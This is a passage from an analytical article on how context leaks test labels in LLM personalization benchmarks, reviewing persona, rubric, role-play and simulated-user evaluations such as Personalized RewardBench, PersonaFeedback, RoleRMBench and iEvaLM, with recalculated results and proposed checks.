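which simplifies to p + q − 1. It is zero if the persona version wins half the time on both counts, and they report it in percentage points. For DPO on Anthropic HHH with retrieved personas, the persona version won 55.8% of personalization comparisons and lost 19.2%, so p is 55.8/75.0, or 74.4%. On quality it won 25.4% and lost 49.4%, so q is 34.0%. The combined gain is 74.4 + 34.0 − 100 = 8.4 points.

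Each cell in the table below shows the figure for retrieved personas first, then the figure for gold personas. The shares of wins are calculated from the published win and loss rates.

| Method and test set | Personalization wins | Quality wins | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, BeaverTails | 75.6% → 80.3% | 70.7% → 74.7% | +46.3 → +55.0 |
| Fine-tuning, BeaverTails | 65.3% → 68.8% | 47.0% → 54.3% | +12.3 → +23.0 |
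| DPO, BeaverTails | 88.2% → 84.5% | 48.5% → 57.1% | +36.8 → +41.6 |
| Examples in the prompt, Anthropic HHH | 57.0% → 59.7% | 45.5% → 52.8% | +2.5 → +12.5 |
| Fine-tuning, Anthropic HHH | 68.5% → 74.1% | 40.8% → 53.8% | +9.3 → +27.8 |
| DPO, Anthropic HHH | 74.4% → 76.5% | 34.0% → 46.5% | +8.4 → +23.0 |

Gold personas gave a larger combined gain than retrieved personas in all six comparisons, by 11.2 points on average. Surprisingly, quality accounts for 8.8 of those points and personalization for only 2.4. On quality, the persona version did worse than the persona-free version in five of the six comparisons with retrieved personas, but better in five of the six with gold personas.

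The quality judge never saw the persona, so a closer fit to the persona could not by itself have raised the score. More likely, a gold persona describes what was good about the response that annotators chose, and so gives the model a hint about how to write a good answer. A leak can therefore raise the score in a writing test, even though the model is not choosing between two responses.

DPO on BeaverTails is an exception on personalization. The persona version won 72.1% of all comparisons with retrieved personas but only 66.3% with gold ones. DPO without personas already steers a model towards the responses that annotators choose. A gold persona may therefore have described much of what the persona-free version was already doing, while a retrieved persona described something different. That would explain the result, but Balepur and colleagues did not test it.

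The judge is also imprecise. It agreed with two of the researchers on 62% of personalization verdicts, where guessing would give 33%. Excluding ties, each share in the table is based on roughly 340 to 430 comparisons, so differences of a few points could be chance. The quality gaps of about 13 points for fine-tuning and DPO on Anthropic HHH are too large to be chance.

### A retrieved persona may simply fit worse

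Even a real gap between gold and retrieved personas reflects more than leakage. A gold persona is derived from both the label and the prompt that the model has to answer, while a retrieved persona is derived from neither. If someone asks about taking brownies to a cake sale, a persona inferred from a question about wedding cakes may be irrelevant, and a model that follows it may write a worse answer. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that irrelevant personas can degrade their model's output.

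In the hacking example, the retrieved persona may even support the rejected response, because that response is a refusal and a user who puts legal and moral guidelines first might well prefer one. If so, the two personas differ in which response they support as well as in how much they reveal about the labeled answer.

The Chatbot Arena experiment avoids this problem because GPT-4 wrote both kinds of criteria for the same prompt and the same two responses. Persona tests could copy that design by adding a persona inferred from the test pair without labels showing which response was chosen. The difference in scores between that persona and the gold one would reflect knowledge of the label, but some of that knowledge could be legitimate information about the user, as with the votes.

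The gap might also understate the leak, because the retrieved personas come from labels too, though not those of the test items. BeaverTails annotators tended to choose detailed responses, so words like "meticulous" and "multiple" are typical of personas inferred from chosen responses, while "concise" is typical of those inferred from rejected ones. A retrieved persona can therefore give the model information about what annotators like in general.

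Balepur and colleagues gave every BeaverTails prompt the same persona, a meticulous user who wants responses that cover several angles. This did better on the combined measure than using no persona. A similar fixed persona also helped on a set of vocabulary memory aids, but not on Anthropic HHH. Learning annotators' general taste from training data is legitimate, but it isn't personalization, since the persona is the same for everyone.

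The advantage of gold personas becomes inconsistent when both systems receive the same persona. Balepur and colleagues compared the DPO model trained on personas with an ordinary DPO model, this time giving personas to both. They also added personas inferred from rejected responses, which represent less common tastes.

| Test set and persona type | Combined gain, retrieved personas | Combined gain, gold personas |
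|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, from chosen responses | +21.3 | +12.5 |
| BeaverTails, from rejected responses | +17.9 | +21.3 |
| Anthropic HHH, from chosen responses | +3.3 | +9.4 |
| Anthropic HHH, from rejected responses | +35.6 | +28.6 |

Gold personas gave the larger gain in only two of the four cases, and the average gains are close, at 19.5 points for retrieved personas and 18.0 for gold ones. This is expected if both models can use the hint, because most of its effect then cancels out. Comparing two systems with the same leaky context is therefore safer than comparing one with a no-context baseline. It is still not entirely safe, because the Chatbot Arena results show that the model that uses context better can gain more from the leak.

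Balepur and colleagues also ran a small test with clean contexts. Eight students wrote 144 personas for questions from the two test sets, then rated the responses of both DPO models from 1 to 5. On BeaverTails questions, the model trained on personas was significantly better at personalization and answered the questions about as well as the other model. On Anthropic HHH, the improvement was minor. Training on inferred personas therefore seems to bring a benefit that leakage cannot explain, at least on BeaverTails.

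### Personas inferred from other choices

Contexts can be very useful even when they are written without the test labels. Pitis and colleagues inferred each user's profile from 32 of that user's choices on other prompts. These profiles raised their fine-tuned model's accuracy by more than 23 points on average, which is more than the vote added on Chatbot Arena.

The gains varied widely between users. For the user who likes storytelling and metaphor, accuracy rose from 31.3% without a profile to 55.5% with one inferred from two choices and 76.4% with one inferred from 32. For a user with a mixture of tastes, including practicality, cultural sensitivity and some humor, a profile inferred from 32 choices raised accuracy only from 53.0% to 60.5%, and even the user's true profile raised it only to 67.2%.

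These users were also unusually easy to describe, since real people are unlikely to be as consistent or as distinct. GPT-4 Turbo invented the users, made their choices and inferred their profiles. It followed the same instructions when inferring a profile as when writing the original. The researchers kept five of their 20 initial profiles, dropping those that GPT-4 applied inconsistently and selecting ones that differed clearly from each other.

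Results for real people are much weaker. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, used choices by 131 Chatbot Arena users and more than 700 users of PRISM, an international dataset of rated conversations with chatbots. They divided each user's choices into a context set and a target set for testing. A model guessed why the user had made each choice in the context set, kept the explanations that led to correct predictions, and used them to write a persona. It then selected the most informative past choices to show alongside the persona.

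With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the persona and past choices together raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 56.7% to 62.0%, while the persona alone lowered it to 53.7%. On PRISM, accuracy was 54.4% with neither, 57.0% with both and 53.8% with the persona alone. Personas helped the 8B model more after the researchers gave it better instructions for writing them, developed with the 70B model. These personas raised its accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% to 59.2%. The margins of error on Chatbot Arena are about ±4 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

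A judge given these personas, which were written from real users' other choices, scored not far above chance, while a judge given Balepur and colleagues' personas, which were written from the test pair, recovered the label about nine times out of ten. The comparison is rough, because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed, and a typical Chatbot Arena user supplied just seven pairs. More data would help, since accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each additional past choice. Still, the difference is so large that scores with personas written from test pairs are a poor guide to how well a judge can do with personas written from past behavior.

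*WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) also used separate data for inferring personas and for testing. The dataset covers 50 famous people, with 100 preference pairs per person for training and 100 for testing. GPT-4 inferred a persona from each person's preferred answers in the training half, and the researchers compared it with a reference description of the same person. On a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.29, compared with 0.26 for a random person's description, so the inferred personas contained little that was specific to the individual. GPT-4 was given the person's name when it wrote the reference description, and it also picked the preferred responses using its knowledge of that person. The reference descriptions and the labels therefore have a common source, even though no test pairs were used to write the descriptions.

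*Value Profiles* separates its data more strictly. It infers each profile from some of a person's ratings and tests it on others. It also uses different people to train and to test the model that reads the profiles, so the model can't learn the test subjects' habits in advance.

Dividing the pairs between the context and target sets can also leak the answer. PRISM users rated several responses at each turn, so one turn can produce several preference pairs. If a user ranked response A above B and B above C, and those two pairs are in the context set, the model can infer the answer to a target pair of A and C without learning anything about the user's tastes. All pairs from a turn, and preferably from a whole conversation, should therefore stay in the same set.

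### Rubrics inferred from labeled pairs

Several recent methods for building reward models infer rubrics from labeled pairs in a similar way. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a model is shown the preferred and rejected responses and prompted to write two to six rubrics that the preferred one satisfies "strictly more". In *CDRRM* (2026), a model writes a rubric that explains the difference between the two responses. A model then uses the rubric to judge the same pair, and the rubric is kept only if the verdict matches the label.

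This filter makes sense for training data because it removes rubrics that fail to explain the preference. In a test, it would badly bias the results because it keeps only the contexts that let a model recover the label. Such rubrics therefore leak the label only if someone uses them to score the pairs they came from.

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) infers rubrics from labeled pairs and discards those that fail to reproduce the label, but it uses the rest only to train a rubric writer and a judge. At test time, the rubric writer sees the prompt and neither response, so it cannot write rubrics with knowledge of the test labels. The resulting 8B system averaged 70.1% across a range of benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for the best existing reward model of similar size.

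A baseline method in *SibylSense* (2026) gives a model several labeled pairs and has it write one general rubric for judging future responses, "without embedding query-specific facts". Such a rubric mostly describes what annotators like in general.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the strictest rule. To prevent what the paper calls "response-aware leakage", its annotators wrote rubrics for 1,147 preference pairs from the instruction alone. Seven LLM judges scored 38.8% to 57.3% without a rubric, 46.7% to 60.4% with rubrics they wrote themselves, and 73.4% to 85.3% with the human rubrics. Each judge scored 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubrics than with its own.

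That is about twice the gain that the fine-tuned model got from knowing the vote on Chatbot Arena, although these annotators had not seen the responses. The gain is large partly because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the rejected response was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Some judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing on these pairs, which left more room for a rubric to help.

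Even with the human rubrics, every judge still got at least 14% of the items wrong. In *Personalized RewardBench*, where judges received the rubric behind each item's label, they got at most 2.2% wrong. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways for this gap to measure leakage, and a clear instruction can also produce a near-perfect score. But when people often disagree about which response is better, a near-perfect score is a good reason to check what the context writers had seen.

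## What happens when responses are written from the same preferences that later score them?

A rubric can reveal the answer even if its author saw no responses, if the responses were written from the rubric. A test maker takes a statement of what a user wants and has a model write one response that satisfies it, labeled as chosen, and another that violates it, labeled as rejected. The same statement later serves as context for the model under test or as a judge's grading key. This method produces thousands of clearly labeled pairs with little effort. But the labels are clear because the statement produced the difference between the responses, so a model that receives the statement only has to recover that difference.

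*Personalized RewardBench* is a well-documented example, because its makers published the instructions behind both responses.

### From a forum post to a preference pair

The questions and rubrics come from an earlier test, *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), which collected posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Each post has a short question as its title and a longer description of what the asker wants to know. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, discarded factual questions and posts with too little description. From each remaining description, it extracted a rubric listing the points that a good answer should address, about five per question in the test set. Annotators compared 100 rubrics with the descriptions and rated them 4.9 out of 5 on average. The asker's earlier posts form a profile.

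Salemi and Zamani hide the rubric from the model that writes the answer. The model gets the title and posts from the profile, and a judge then scores the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each point of the rubric. The final score is the average divided by two, so it runs from 0 to 1. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026), which uses the same data in its experiments, also treats the rubric as a grading key.

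Such a rubric would be legitimate as a context because it comes from the asker's own description, which existed before the answers. It may be incomplete, since askers don't always mention everything they want, but nobody fitted it to a label.

*Personalized RewardBench* reverses the arrangement by giving the rubric to the writer. For each of 2,830 test questions, a model received the title, the profile and the rubric, and wrote two answers of at most 100 words each. The prompt for the chosen answer presented the rubric as points the user expects to see, while the prompt for the rejected answer presented the same points as ones the user "DOESN'T expect to see" and told the model to avoid them.

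One user asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The rubric includes communication with the supervisor, a comparison of proposed methodologies and the effect on productivity. The chosen answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor and suggests changing the methodology. The rejected answer recommends shifting the research towards a newer discipline and doesn't address whether to tell the supervisor. Both answers refer to the user's past posts.

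Human raters then scored the answers against the rubrics. On a scale from 0 to 1, chosen answers averaged 0.97 and rejected ones 0.12. The chosen answer scored higher in 2,827 of the 2,830 pairs and tied in the other three.

A judge using the same kind of rubric agrees with people much less often on ordinary answers. Salemi and Zamani had people compare 100 pairs of answers from models that had not seen the rubric. The 32B version of Qwen 2.5, judging with the rubric, agreed with them in 73% of cases. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the same model agreed with the raters in 97.5% of cases. The people in the first study judged by the full description rather than the rubric, which probably explains part of the difference. Even so, pairs written to follow and to violate a rubric are unusually easy to judge with that rubric.

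### What the near-perfect score proves

Without a profile, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in each of the benchmark's three domains. It was also tested in an "oracle" setting, where it received both the profile and the true rubric.

| | Arts & Entertainment | Lifestyle & Personal Development | Society & Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 767 | 989 | 1,074 |
| Best accuracy without a profile | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
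| Accuracy with the rubric | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Better of two style-only classifiers | 65.0% | 64.5% | 64.9% |
| Word overlap with the rubric, chosen answers | 0.317 | 0.303 | 0.338 |
| Word overlap with the rubric, rejected answers | 0.179 | 0.175 | 0.210 |

With the rubric, the model gets only about 41 of the 2,830 pairs wrong. This is good evidence that few labels are wrong and that the rubric distinguishes the two answers in each pair, since the model would make more errors if many pairs were ambiguous.

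The makers also conclude that current models fall short because of a "fundamental inability to accurately infer and apply user-specific alignment criteria." The oracle result can't support the claim about inference, because a model given the rubric doesn't have to infer it. A user's old posts also may not contain enough information to work out the rubric. The PhD student's posts show a habit of seeking the supervisor's guidance, so a model might guess that communication matters. It would have more trouble guessing that the student wants two methodologies compared this time, because that depends on the current situation rather than a lasting preference.

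The best accuracy any model could reach from the title and the profile is therefore unknown. It is at least what models already achieve without the profile, but it could be far below 98%. If so, much of the 23-to-25-point gap would be impossible to close.

Salemi and Zamani's results suggest that the asker's post history helps to a limited extent. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.468 on the rubrics with the title alone and 0.471 with relevant posts from the asker's profile added. Adding a planner, a small model trained to predict the rubric from the title and the posts, raised the score to 0.534. The weaker Gemma 2 (9B) gained more, going from 0.327 to 0.400 with the posts and 0.457 with the planner. Scores rose as the planner received more of the asker's posts, so the posts contain useful information.

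The Qwen judge gave the chosen answers in *Personalized RewardBench* an average score of 0.86 and the rejected ones 0.39. That gap of 0.47 between the constructed pairs is much larger than the 0.07 by which the best use of history improved GPT-4o-mini's answers. The comparison is rough because the answers differ in length and come from different models. Still, a real system choosing between two plausible answers would rarely face a choice as easy as these pairs are for a model that has the rubric.

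### Testing the checks for shortcuts

If the two instructions produced responses that differed in superficial ways, such as length or stock phrases, a reward model might pass an item using those cues alone. The paper reports several checks and concludes that reward models do not rely on superficial cues.

The makers first measured word overlap with ROUGE-1, which compares single words and runs from 0 to 1. The two answers in a pair score about 0.4 against each other, so they are fairly similar on the surface. But the chosen answers share 1.6 to 1.8 times as many words with the rubric as the rejected ones do. The makers take this as a sign that the answers differ in how well they follow the rubric, not in style.

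For a reward model that sees only the title and the answers, this is a reasonable defense, because the model can't compare an answer with a rubric it doesn't have. For a model that does have the rubric, the same figures describe a shortcut, which is to pick the answer that repeats more of the rubric's words. How well that would work depends on how much the difference in overlap varies from pair to pair. In Arts & Entertainment the average difference is 0.317 − 0.179 = 0.138. If the differences follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the shortcut finds the chosen answer with probability

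Φ(0.138/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a spread of 0.2 the shortcut would be right 75% of the time, and with a spread of 0.1 it would be right 92% of the time. These spreads are invented, but anyone with the benchmark could run the rule and see how much of the oracle's accuracy requires more than matching words.

The makers also trained two simple classifiers to tell chosen from rejected answers by style alone. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used five features, including length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary. Their accuracy was 61% to 65%, which the makers consider too low for style to be a reliable guide. That is still 11 to 15 points above guessing, while the best model without a profile is only 22 to 26 points above it. Some reward models, such as InternLM2-1.8B at 48.6% to 58.9%, scored lower than the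 classifiers. The classifiers had the advantage of training on pairs from the benchmark, so their scores show that stylistic cues exist, but not that reward models use them.

Paraphrasing gives better evidence on that point. The makers had a model reword every answer while keeping its meaning, then retested six reward models. No model's average accuracy changed by more than 2.1 points, so these models apparently don't depend on exact wording. Paraphrasing rightly preserves the planted difference in content, so an answer that avoided the supervisor still does. The check therefore cannot show that this difference resembles a real user's preference. It also doesn't test the word-matching shortcut, because the six reward models never saw the rubric.

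The paper cites the 97.5% agreement between the judge and the human raters as strong evidence against what it calls "prompt leakage". This agreement shows that the judge applies rubrics much as people do, but it can't show whether the pairs are artificially easy, because the raters had the same rubrics and would find the same planted difference.

Qwen 2.5 (32B) both wrote the benchmark's answers and graded answers in later tests, so its grades may be biased toward its own writing. Another benchmark suggests that such a bias would have little effect on the ranking of other models. *RankJudge* (2026) replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the writer of its test pairs. The rank correlation between the two leaderboards, where 1 means identical order, was 0.917 for all 21 judges and 0.979 without the two models that wrote the pairs. However, the new set had only 107 usable pairs, and the accuracies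 could be inflated even if the ranking is stable.

### Personal preference or a worse answer?

*Personalized RewardBench* is meant to isolate personal preference by pairing answers that are equally good in general. The human ratings don't fully confirm that the answers are equally good. In Society & Culture, chosen answers scored 4.97 out of 5 on helpfulness and rejected ones 4.30. Both scores are high, but a reward model only has to rank the two answers, and it can rank many pairs correctly from a modest difference in quality.

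The difference follows from the instructions. The rubric lists what the asker wanted to know, so a model told to avoid those points will often write a less useful answer. In the PhD example, even a reader who knows nothing about the student can see that the rejected answer doesn't address the question.

The makers acknowledge part of this when they explain why models do so well without a profile. They write that personal rubrics overlap with general ideas of a good answer, and that talking to one's supervisor is ordinary professional advice. They attribute the remaining gap of more than 20 points to "genuinely personal preferences". Some of it could instead come from pairs in which one answer is plainly better but the model chose the other. Showing people the title and the two answers, without the profile or the rubric, would help settle this. If they chose correctly 90% of the time, personalization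 would not explain most of the gap.

Adding the raw profile to the prompt lowered the accuracy of standard reward models, although profiles should raise accuracy if the preferred answer depends on what a particular user wants and the profile reveals it. The researchers attribute the drop to a mismatch with training, since these models learned from prompts and responses without long histories. The way the pairs were constructed may also have contributed. The writer used the profile for both answers, and in the PhD example the rejected one mentions more of the student's background, including ethnomusicology and open-source ethics. A model that rewards references to the profile could easily prefer it.

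A planner like Salemi and Zamani's, which turns the profile into a predicted rubric, brought accuracy back to the no-profile level and often above it. This shows that reward models can use a short list of points better than many old posts. But the planner had trained on LaMP-QA's rubrics, so it had also learned what askers tend to want. Giving it the title alone would separate that general knowledge from what it learns about the individual.

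The benchmark's makers also trained reward models on Chatbot Arena data with five methods, with and without a summary of the user. For models based on Llama 3.1 (8B), the summary improved 12 of 15 results, and the average over all 15 rose by 2.1 points. For the smaller Llama 3.2 (3B), it improved only five of 15, and the average fell by 1.3 points. Even with the summary, none of these models scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash did without any profile. So the benchmark's own results are only weak evidence that a user's history can determine which response in a pair is preferred, while the rubric determines this for nearly all pairs.

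### Training a model to spot the persona

*PersonaFeedback* applies a related method to training data. It uses GPT-4o-mini's answers to build 10,000 preference pairs for reward models. In each pair, the chosen response is the one the model wrote with the user's persona in its prompt, and the rejected response is the one it wrote without the persona. No person judged which was better, so the label indicates only which prompt the model received.

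Nine human evaluators labeled the test items by reading the persona and picking the response that fitted it best and was most helpful. Easy items pair a helpful response that fits the persona with one that is more general or doesn't match it. Medium and Hard items pair responses of similar quality, and the evaluators agreed less often on the Hard ones. The Easy items are therefore the closest to the training pairs.

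The researchers trained three small models on general helpfulness data, then trained versions on that data plus the persona pairs. The table gives accuracy on questions written for a specific persona, with and without those pairs in training.

| Base model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 33.6% → 85.9% | 61.6% → 68.3% | 54.7% → 57.1% |
| Gemma (2B) | 71.7% → 88.5% | 64.2% → 71.5% | 57.3% → 61.0% |
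| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | 59.6% → 88.7% | 64.3% → 71.2% | 62.7% → 64.8% |

The average gain is 33 points on Easy items, 7 on Medium and 3 on Hard. After training, the 0.5B model outscores a 70B reward model on Easy items, 85.9% to 85.2%, but trails it by 13 points on Hard ones. A model that small probably learned to recognize a response written with a persona rather than to understand users. Recognizing the persona is enough when the other response is generic, but it helps little when both are personalized.

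The 0.5B model's first score supports the same conclusion. It was 33.6%, so reversing the model's choices would have given 66.4%. The responses in the Easy pairs must therefore differ in some way that a model trained only on general helpfulness can detect, even if that model tended to prefer the wrong one.

Level of detail is a likely candidate. Another reward model rated the responses on five general qualities, including verbosity. Picking the more verbose response was right for 84% of the Easy items, 70% of the Medium and 61% of the Hard. That reward model's overall preference was right for only 77% of the Easy items. A response that draws on a persona has more to mention, so it tends to be more detailed.

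*PersonaFeedback* reasonably presents the decline from 84% to 61% as evidence that harder items demand more than a single surface quality. It also reports that the five ratings correlate only weakly with the labels across all responses. This is less reassuring because the correlation pools answers to different questions, and an answer can be less verbose than most in the collection but still the more verbose of its pair.

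As precautions, the researchers had a model rephrase questions that revealed the persona's traits, and their prompt for making a response worse required the same word count. But that prompt allowed the model to make the response less personalized or less helpful, so general quality can differ within these pairs as well.

### Is the response written with the persona better?

Labeling the persona version as chosen assumes that using a persona improves a response. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested this assumption in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, using facts about users drawn from real chatbot conversations. They gave models relevant facts and collected 1,101 human judgments of the resulting responses. In 54.6% of cases, people found the personalized response no better than a generic one. LLM judges gave inflated scores that matched human preferences poorly. If these results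 hold for other data, a rule that always prefers the persona version will produce many labels that people wouldn't support, and checking them with an LLM judge won't reveal the problem.

The benefit also seems to depend on the user. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), responses written with a profile won 62.8% of comparisons for expressive users and 61.3% for critical ones, but only 43.9% for lenient users and 39.5% for silent ones. Their win rate was highest at the start of a conversation, at about half, and fell to 39.6% after four or more earlier turns. Length may explain part of this, since most of the assistants wrote shorter responses when they had a profile, and those that shortened them most tended to lose most often.

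### Hiding the preference from the evaluator

Responses written from a stated preference can still test inference if the model under test has to find the preference for itself. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) starts with a plan for how each fact about a user should affect the answer. For example, if a user first insists on online options and later prefers hybrid ones, the newer preference alone should decide the answer. A model turns the plan into a conversation history, then writes one correct response and one with a single planned error, such as following the outdated preference. The two responses must be comparable in correctness, relevance, completeness, specificity and style. LLM evaluators see the history, the user's request and one response at a time, but not the plan.

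Liu and colleagues also checked that the history contains enough information, a step missing from the oracle test in *Personalized RewardBench*. On a sample of 100 scenarios, annotators worked out from the material how much each fact should matter, and 86.3% of their final assignments matched the plan. People with the same information as the evaluators caught 94.4% of the errors in which a response neglected a preference that applied, while the best LLM evaluator caught 63.9%. Missing information therefore can't explain the evaluators' failures.

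One type of error is produced the same way as the rejected responses in *PersonaFeedback*'s training pairs, by a writer who saw only the user's request, not the history. Four evaluators recognized between 16% and 66% of these responses as neglecting the user's preferences, while most models in *PersonaFeedback* got well over 80% of the Easy items right. The figures aren't directly comparable, because picking the better of two responses is easier than judging one alone. But matching the responses' detail and style probably also removed cues that make a generic response easy to spot.

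## Do role-play, steerability and simulated-user tests leak in the same way?

Role-play, steerability and simulated-user tests leak in different ways because their contexts and answer keys have different origins. Some tests of film recommenders use a simulated user that is told which film the recommender has to find and often gives away the title. In role-play tests, the context includes a character profile, and the chosen response may come from the same novel as the character. Survey tests use a real person's answers to some questions to predict their answers to others, so they can leak when two questions are nearly the same. Steerability tests, which measure how far a model's behavior shifts when the context changes, can leak in the same way. The leak in recommender tests is large and well documented, but for the other tests the evidence shows only that a leak is possible.

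### A character and a line from the same book

Role-play chatbots speak as a character, and their developers need reward models that can judge whether a reply suits the character and the story. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for such reward models, RoleRMBench, and a new reward model, RoleRM. Each test item has a character profile, which might begin "You are Harry Potter", followed by the dialogue so far and two candidate replies. The profile and the dialogue are the conditioning context.

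The benchmark has seven sub-tasks. The table compares RoleRM with GPT-4o and with InternLM2 (20B), which had the highest average score among the existing open reward models.

| Sub-task | What a good reply does | InternLM2 | GPT-4o | RoleRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Introduces, advances and connects the story | 70.4% | 66.7% | 90.7% |
| Scene transition | Moves smoothly between times or places | 72.7% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
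| Role consistency | Keeps the character's identity, tone and worldview | 67.6% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| Instruction following | Carries out requests, or refuses them in character | 76.0% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Safety | Avoids unsafe content without breaking character | 66.1% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| Multi-turn coherence | Stays consistent with the earlier dialogue | 68.3% | 66.7% | 82.5% |
| Attractiveness | Keeps the user interested | 75.0% | 67.6% | 88.2% |
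| Average | | 70.6% | 69.1% | 88.3% |

RoleRM's average is 17.7 points above InternLM2's, a relative gain of 25%, which is presumably the source of the paper's headline figure of "over 24%". The published percentages fit a benchmark of about 430 pairs, with 50 to 71 in each sub-task, so a sub-task score could easily be off by 10 points, but the overall lead is far too large to be chance.

Whether the context could reveal the chosen reply depends on where the context and the reply came from. Ding and colleagues drew on four existing role-play collections. One, CoSER, has dialogues from 771 books, along with plot summaries and the characters' experiences and inner thoughts. Another, CharacterEval, takes dialogues from novels and scripts. According to the paper, every chosen reply derives from a line a person wrote for a novel, film or TV show. Where a collection had no ready-made pairs, the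 language model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote alternative replies. It also reworded the original lines so that a reward model could not rely on telling human prose from machine prose.

DeepSeek then discarded unsuitable pairs, and three annotators, who could see the profile and dialogue, judged the rest. They kept a pair only if the chosen reply was better on at least one criterion and no worse on the others. Of 1,000 initial samples, 172 remained after both steps. The answer key therefore depends partly on whether a line came from a published work and partly on the annotators' judgment.

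These profiles can share a source with the chosen reply, even though nobody wrote them to explain a test pair. Llama 405B did write personas for that purpose in the work of Balepur and colleagues. If someone summarizes a character from a whole novel, the summary may draw on the scene that contains the chosen line. Suppose a profile mentions that a woman lies to protect her brother, and in the test dialogue a policeman asks her where he is. She lies in the original line and tells the truth in the alternative. The profile points to the answer because its writer had read the scene. A developer who writes a profile for a new story does not know how each scene will turn out.

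The hint would be weaker if DeepSeek had the same profile when it wrote the alternative, because both replies could then reflect it. A short profile of a whole character also has little room for the details of one scene. The dialogue so far is less of a concern, because a real chatbot would have it too and a reply that follows naturally from it deserves a higher score. A model might recognize a famous line from its training data, but that would be contamination, and the rewording makes exact recall less useful.

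A model might also identify the chosen reply without using the profile. The annotators' criteria included general qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence, so many of the chosen replies are probably better for any character. Ding and colleagues do not report scores with the profile withheld, so it is unknown how much the profile helps. RoleRM scores lowest on role consistency, the sub-task that should depend most on the profile.

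The way the pairs were made may also hint at which reply was chosen, because often the chosen reply is a reworded human line and the rejected one is new text written by a model. Disagreement among annotators fell from 14.2% to 2.8% after the rewording, which Ding and colleagues take as evidence that the rewording removed clues about a reply's origin. The drop shows that people judge the reworded pairs more consistently, but a trained model might still be able to tell a paraphrase from new text.

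RoleRM would have had a better chance than other models of learning such a trace, because its training data included 50,000 samples from the same four collections, though not the test pairs themselves. It also learned from annotators who ranked replies by the benchmark's own criteria, a legitimate advantage that could account for its whole lead. A classifier trained only on style, like the two in *Personalized RewardBench*, would be an easy way to start separating these explanations. For now, RoleRMBench is exposed to leakage, but its results don't prove that it leaks.

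### Simulated users who name the film

The evidence is much stronger for conversational recommender systems, which ask users about their taste and then suggest items. Tests with real people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the user. *How Reliable is Your Simulator?* (Zhu, Huang and Sang, 2024) examines iEvaLM, a prominent simulator of this kind. iEvaLM receives an existing conversation about films and the title of a target film, which it treats as what the user wants. It then talks with the recommender for up to five turns, and the recommender succeeds if its suggestions include the target.

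The simulator has the full label, and its messages are part of the recommender's context. Zhu and colleagues found that the film's title sometimes reached the recommender through the existing conversation and sometimes through the simulator's replies.

They measured the effect with Recall@k, the share of conversations in which the target is among the recommender's top k suggestions. They then recalculated it without the successful conversations that contained a leak. The table shows Recall@k before and after this removal for four recommenders on two datasets, ReDial and the film part of OpenDialKG. ChatGPT here is a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023.

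| Recommender | ReDial, Recall@1 | ReDial, Recall@50 | OpenDialKG, Recall@1 | OpenDialKG, Recall@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 3.3% → 1.1% | 57.5% → 45.1% | 26.9% → 8.6% | 60.3% → 36.7% |
| BARCOR | 3.2% → 3.2% | 49.9% → 43.0% | 27.3% → 19.8% | 54.0% → 36.9% |
| UniCRS | 21.9% → 2.9% | 71.8% → 62.1% | 28.0% → 16.7% | 64.6% → 46.1% |
| ChatGPT | 22.0% → 4.4% | 81.6% → 64.1% | 42.5% → 12.7% | 94.1% → 91.2% |

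The largest relative drops are in Recall@1, where the recommender has to put the target first. On OpenDialKG, ChatGPT's score fell from 42.5% to 12.7%, and its rank fell from first to third, behind BARCOR and UniCRS. Zhu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT still performs best, which is true on their other five measures. They also say that KBRD beats BARCOR when it can use the leaks but otherwise comes last. Both parts of that claim hold on four of the six measures.

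The leaks came mostly from the simulator on ReDial and mostly from the existing conversations on OpenDialKG. On ReDial, excluding only the simulator's leaks cut UniCRS's Recall@1 from 21.9% to 8.1%, while excluding only those in the existing conversations cut it to 20.4%. On OpenDialKG, excluding the leaks in the existing conversations cut ChatGPT's Recall@1 from 42.5% to 24.3%, while excluding the simulator's leaks made almost no difference.

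These drops probably overstate the effect of the leaks, because the method, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, removes leaky conversations that succeeded but keeps leaky ones that failed. Suppose 60 of 100 conversations are clean, and the recommender succeeds in 18 of the clean ones (30%) and 30 of the 40 leaky ones, for an overall score of 48%. Removing the 30 leaky successes leaves 18 successes in 70 conversations, or 26%, which is lower than the 30% it scored on clean conversations.

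A few scores rose when Zhu and colleagues excluded the leaks in existing conversations. ChatGPT's Recall@50 on ReDial, for example, went from 81.6% to 83.3%. Deleting successes cannot by itself raise a success rate, so something else must have changed, perhaps because the results vary between runs. Small differences in these figures therefore mean little. A score on the clean conversations alone would be easier to interpret.

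All four recommenders also made a very high share of their successful recommendations on the first turn, before they had used anything the simulator said. Their success depended mainly on the conversation they started from, so the test was a weaker measure than its design suggests of how well they find out what a user wants.

### Hiding the title is not enough

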